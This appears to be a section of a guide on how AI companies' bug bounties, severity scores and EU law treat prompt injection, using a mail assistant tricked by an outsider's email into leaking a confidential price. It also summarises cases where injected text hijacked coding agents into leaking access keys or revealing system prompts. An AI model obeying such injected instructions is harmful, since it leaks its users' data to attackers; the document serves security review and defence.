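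In October 2025, Google opened a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Press reports seem to conflict over whether it covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections as excluded, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. But according to heise's *Google*, an injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives an example similar to the mail assistant, in which an injection summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The most likely reading is that Google excludes injections that only change what a model writes and pays for those that affect another person's data.

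Google's rewards depend on the product and the harm. Reporting an attack that modifies a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product such as Gemini and up to $15,000 for a standard one. Reporting an attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 for either. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that bonuses for novelty and a good report can raise a payment to $30,000.

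Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company left jailbreaks out of its bug bounty programme. They usually affect only the user's own session, so the harm is hard to assess. Duplicates are also hard to identify, which matters because the programme pays only the first person to report a flaw. The first reason doesn't apply to prompt injection through an email, because the attacker and the victim are different people.

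OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that may not "meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The programme covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. Microsoft could thus rate an attack as a Critical vulnerability that OpenAI would receive as a safety issue. The label may matter less inside OpenAI, where staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes, according to SecurityWeek.

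OpenAI's programme also requires the hijacking to be reproducible at least half the time. That makes reports much easier to check, and Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed on a second try. But attacks below the threshold can still be dangerous. If an attacker sends ten employees an email that works 20% of the time, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the outcomes are independent. A product team can use the threshold to decide whom to pay, but should also fix attacks that fall below it.

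OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs separate campaigns for the ones that worry it most. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions.

Anthropic's May 2026 rules cover flaws in its infrastructure and code but exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. They don't mention prompt injection, so a researcher whose injected text makes the coding agent Claude Code run a command would have to show that the software around the model is at fault. In a mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code can change any file in the working folder, and other software may then run that file. Anthropic holds whoever switched the mode on responsible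 for this risk. The company accepts jailbreak reports by email and runs a separate model-safety bounty, whose participants apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

| Company | Injection in scope | Excluded | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, if it takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges | System prompt extraction; content issues get no severity | The classification sets severity, not payment |
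| Google | Yes, if it harms a victim's account or data | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content problems | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI | Yes, under the safety programme, if it works at least half the time | Jailbreaks and content bypasses without demonstrated harm | Up to $7,500 for safety reports |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | $100 if a report only leads to better documentation; the rules give no general scale |

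Outside buyers pay for some of what these companies exclude. 0DIN, an independent bounty programme, offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $100 for a system prompt, compared with $15,000 for a model's weights.

A maker that opens its own bounty also has to prepare for bad reports. Google stopped taking product reports in its open-source programme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Anthropic asks for a working proof of concept and may close theoretical reports written by AI. Requiring a working proof of concept seems sensible, as long as the maker accepts a success rate over many attempts as proof.

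### Reports that companies declined or kept quiet

The engineer John Russell reported four issues in Microsoft Copilot that he regarded as flaws allowing risky behaviour. According to TecnetOne, they included direct and indirect injections that exposed the system prompt. Microsoft declined to treat any of the four as a vulnerability, saying they didn't meet its official criteria.

Microsoft's position on the system prompt is defensible. Its published rules exclude this kind of extraction, and a system prompt that contains no secrets is not another customer's data. Security also shouldn't depend on keeping the prompt hidden. In Russell's favour, a system prompt can describe the tools and restrictions that an attacker needs to know about. An indirect injection that makes the assistant print its instructions also shows that whoever wrote the injected document has some control over the assistant,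 and testers should next check what else that person can make it do.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw, reported by Varonis, that let a crafted link send out a user's data. Microsoft did patch that flaw. The different outcomes are consistent with the boundary test. A reviewer who wants a vendor to act should therefore show that the attack can extract an invented secret from a test account, not just that the model follows the injected instruction.

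Vendors sometimes accept a finding without announcing it. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that injected text could hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub running in GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on code, and make them leak access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic paid a $100 bounty, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum. None published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability.

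When a vendor fixes a service on its own servers, failing to announce the fix does little harm, because every customer gets it at once. It does more harm with tools like these, because customers can keep running an old version and need an advisory to know that they should update. Missing entries also distort counts such as OWASP's.

### What a severity score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on answers to fixed questions. The questions cover how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. They also cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether people can still use the system).

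For example, the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) records a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. An attacker could exploit it over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user involvement. The attack could expose a great deal of confidential data beyond the flawed component, but didn't affect integrity or availability. These ratings give a score of 8.6 under CVSS version 3.1, which is high. Each rating was fairly definite because the flaw was a missing access check.

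An injection that works only some of the time fits CVSS less well, because CVSS has no metric for success rate. The closest is the attack requirements metric in the newer version 4.0, where the value "present" covers attacks that may need several attempts. But an email that works 2% of the time and one that works 64% of the time both get that value. A supplier can also alter the success rate by changing the model, without any change to the CVSS values.

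The mail assistant's leak raises several judgement calls under version 4.0:

- The attack arrives over the network and needs no privileges, since anyone can send the email.
- Complexity is low if the product has no filter, and probably high if the attacker has to get past one.
- Attack requirements are present, because the email may fail on some runs.
- A user has to take part, because the manager asks for the draft and then sends it.
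- The loss of confidentiality is high if the price could seriously damage the negotiations. A lunch menu from the same folder would rate much lower.
- Version 4.0 scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems, and assessors could disagree about whether the employer's file store is part of the assistant.

Two competent assessors could easily place this leak in different severity bands, so a review should record the answers and the measured success rate next to the score.

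### What OWASP's scoring system adds

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, for agents. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount for what the agent can do. The reasoning is that a database flaw becomes more serious when an agent can read the results and email them to a competitor. The calculation is:

*uplift* = (10 − *CVSS*) × (*factor sum* ÷ 10) × *threat multiplier*

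*AIVSS* = (*CVSS* + *uplift*) × *mitigation factor*

Each of ten factors gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

Suppose an assessor gives the mail assistant's leak a CVSS score of 6.0. The factors might look like this:

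| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | A person sends every email |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can search and save drafts, but little else |
| Natural language control | 1 | Ordinary text drives its tool calls |
| Use of context | 0.5 | It acts on a limited set of mail and files |
| Non-determinism | 1 | The same email may work or fail, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show the tool calls but not why the model made them |
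| Persistence | 0.5 | It remembers only the current conversation |
| Changing identity | 0.5 | It takes on the permissions of the user it serves |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own tools or code |

The factors add up to 4.5. With a working demonstration, the uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.7, and the final score is 7.7, which moves the leak from medium to high.

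The score gives reviewers a reason to consider the agent's powers, but the formula still omits the success rate. Lowering non-determinism from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score only from 7.7 to 7.6. Letting the assistant send mail without approval raises the autonomy factor from 0 to 1 and the score to 8.1, before any change in the CVSS answers. That increase seems small for removing the only person who might have stopped the leak, and it results from giving all ten factors equal weight.

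The mitigation factor can also bring a score below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". With strong protection, the mail assistant would score 5.2, below its CVSS score of 6.0. OWASP describes the factor's value of 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it using results from real deployments. It also warns against averaging scores or ranking findings by decimals within a band.

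When a finding's uplift is much larger than its original CVSS score, OWASP's most useful advice is to reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the technical flaw, because the danger comes mainly from how the company has deployed the agent. OWASP is also working on decision trees that would lead a team from its circumstances to an action. These may suit a release review better than a number, since the team has to choose between shipping, fixing and waiting.

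### Who can fix what

Three parties can usually do something about an injection, but they control different parts of the product.

| Party | What it can change | What the others need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model's training, its own filters and servers, and how long it keeps prompts | Notice of model changes, test results for the version on sale, and prompt reports of breaches |
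| Product maker | The system prompt, tools, permissions, display of drafts and logs | A list of unresolved weaknesses, safe default settings, and an address for reports |
| Customer | Which folders and accounts it connects, who may use the assistant, and optional settings | Reports of suspicious drafts, and a contact who can act on a warning |

The product maker should be responsible for the leaked-price finding. The supplier can make the model less likely to obey the email, but it doesn't know which of the employer's files are confidential. The customer can move the memo to a restricted folder, but the manager probably needs to search that folder for her own work. Only the maker can stop the assistant from searching the folder while answering an outsider.

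The maker may still need the supplier's help, for instance to learn why a new model version follows instructions in an email that the old version ignored. The contract should specify who answers such questions and how quickly. The breach at Fireworks also showed that a maker can depend on a supplier to learn which customers to warn.

Passing a risk to the customer is fair when the customer understands it and has a real choice. Anthropic's rule about automatically accepted edits gives the user that choice, because the user has to switch the mode on. If the mail assistant searched every folder by default, with a warning on page 40 of the manual, neither condition would be met. Reviewers should ask whether an ordinary administrator could find the setting, understand it and still use the product with the safer choice.

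### What the law requires in Europe

Bounty rules bind nobody except the company and the people who take part, whereas several EU laws impose duties whatever label a company chooses.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. These duties also cover products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements, including those on secure design, apply from 11 December 2027.

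The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition makes no exception for weaknesses that come from a model, so a manufacturer probably couldn't avoid reporting an exploited prompt injection by calling it a model limitation. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, so a researcher's demonstration on test accounts would not be enough.

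Whether a hosted service falls under the Act depends on how the maker supplies it. A mail assistant with a phone app or desktop program is a product, and the Act also covers the maker's own servers if the app needs them for one of its functions. An assistant that people use only through a website is generally outside the Act. A rented model that its supplier designed independently probably doesn't count as part of the maker's product, but a severe incident involving that model could still affect the product and have to be reported.

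Hosted services may instead fall under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that covers many medium-sized and large cloud providers. Member states implement it through their own laws, so details vary by country.

Article 15 of the AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It says technical measures should, where appropriate, address problems including "model flaws" and inputs designed to make a model err. This wording supports the view that an injection is a vulnerability whatever its cause.

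An ordinary mail assistant is unlikely to be high-risk under the EU AI Act, but a program that ranks job applicants generally is. The Act originally applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so makers of such systems should check the amended text before relying on the original date. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties, including protecting the model and reporting serious incidents.

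Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the duty to report depends on whether personal data got out, regardless of the technical cause. The employer that uses the mail assistant is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the maker is normally a processor, which handles it on the employer's behalf. A maker that discovers a breach must tell the employer without undue delay. The employer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the people affected.

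| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product | The manufacturer, to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident |
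| NIS2 | A significant incident at a covered provider | The provider, to its national authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a final report a month after the second notice |
| GDPR | A personal-data breach that may put people at risk | The controller, to the data protection authority | 72 hours |

One attack can trigger several of these duties or none. A packaging price is not personal data, so its theft alone wouldn't require a GDPR notice. If the same draft included an employee's salary, the theft might require one. If a criminal had exploited the flaw in the maker's phone app, the maker could owe a report under the Cyber Resilience Act whether or not the draft contained personal data.

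The 24-hour deadline affects the release review because a team that first has to argue about whether an injection is a vulnerability could easily use up the day. Reviewers can ask who would make that decision on a weekend, and whether the team could tell from the logs that an attack was real.

In the United States, breach notification depends largely on state laws, which differ in the types of data they cover and the deadlines they set. A maker with customers in many states therefore needs to know what leaked and where the affected people live.

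### Standards that reviewers cite

ETSI's baseline for AI security, EN 304 223, is voluntary unless a company has promised in a contract to follow it. Following it may help a company show that it took reasonable care, but doesn't by itself prove compliance with the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is also voluntary. It applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It helps a company organise its work and find gaps, but it isn't a test that a product can pass.

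A customer can make parts of either document binding by writing them into a purchase contract. For the mail assistant, a deadline for reporting exploited injections and a named person to receive the reports would be easier to enforce than a general promise to follow the standard.
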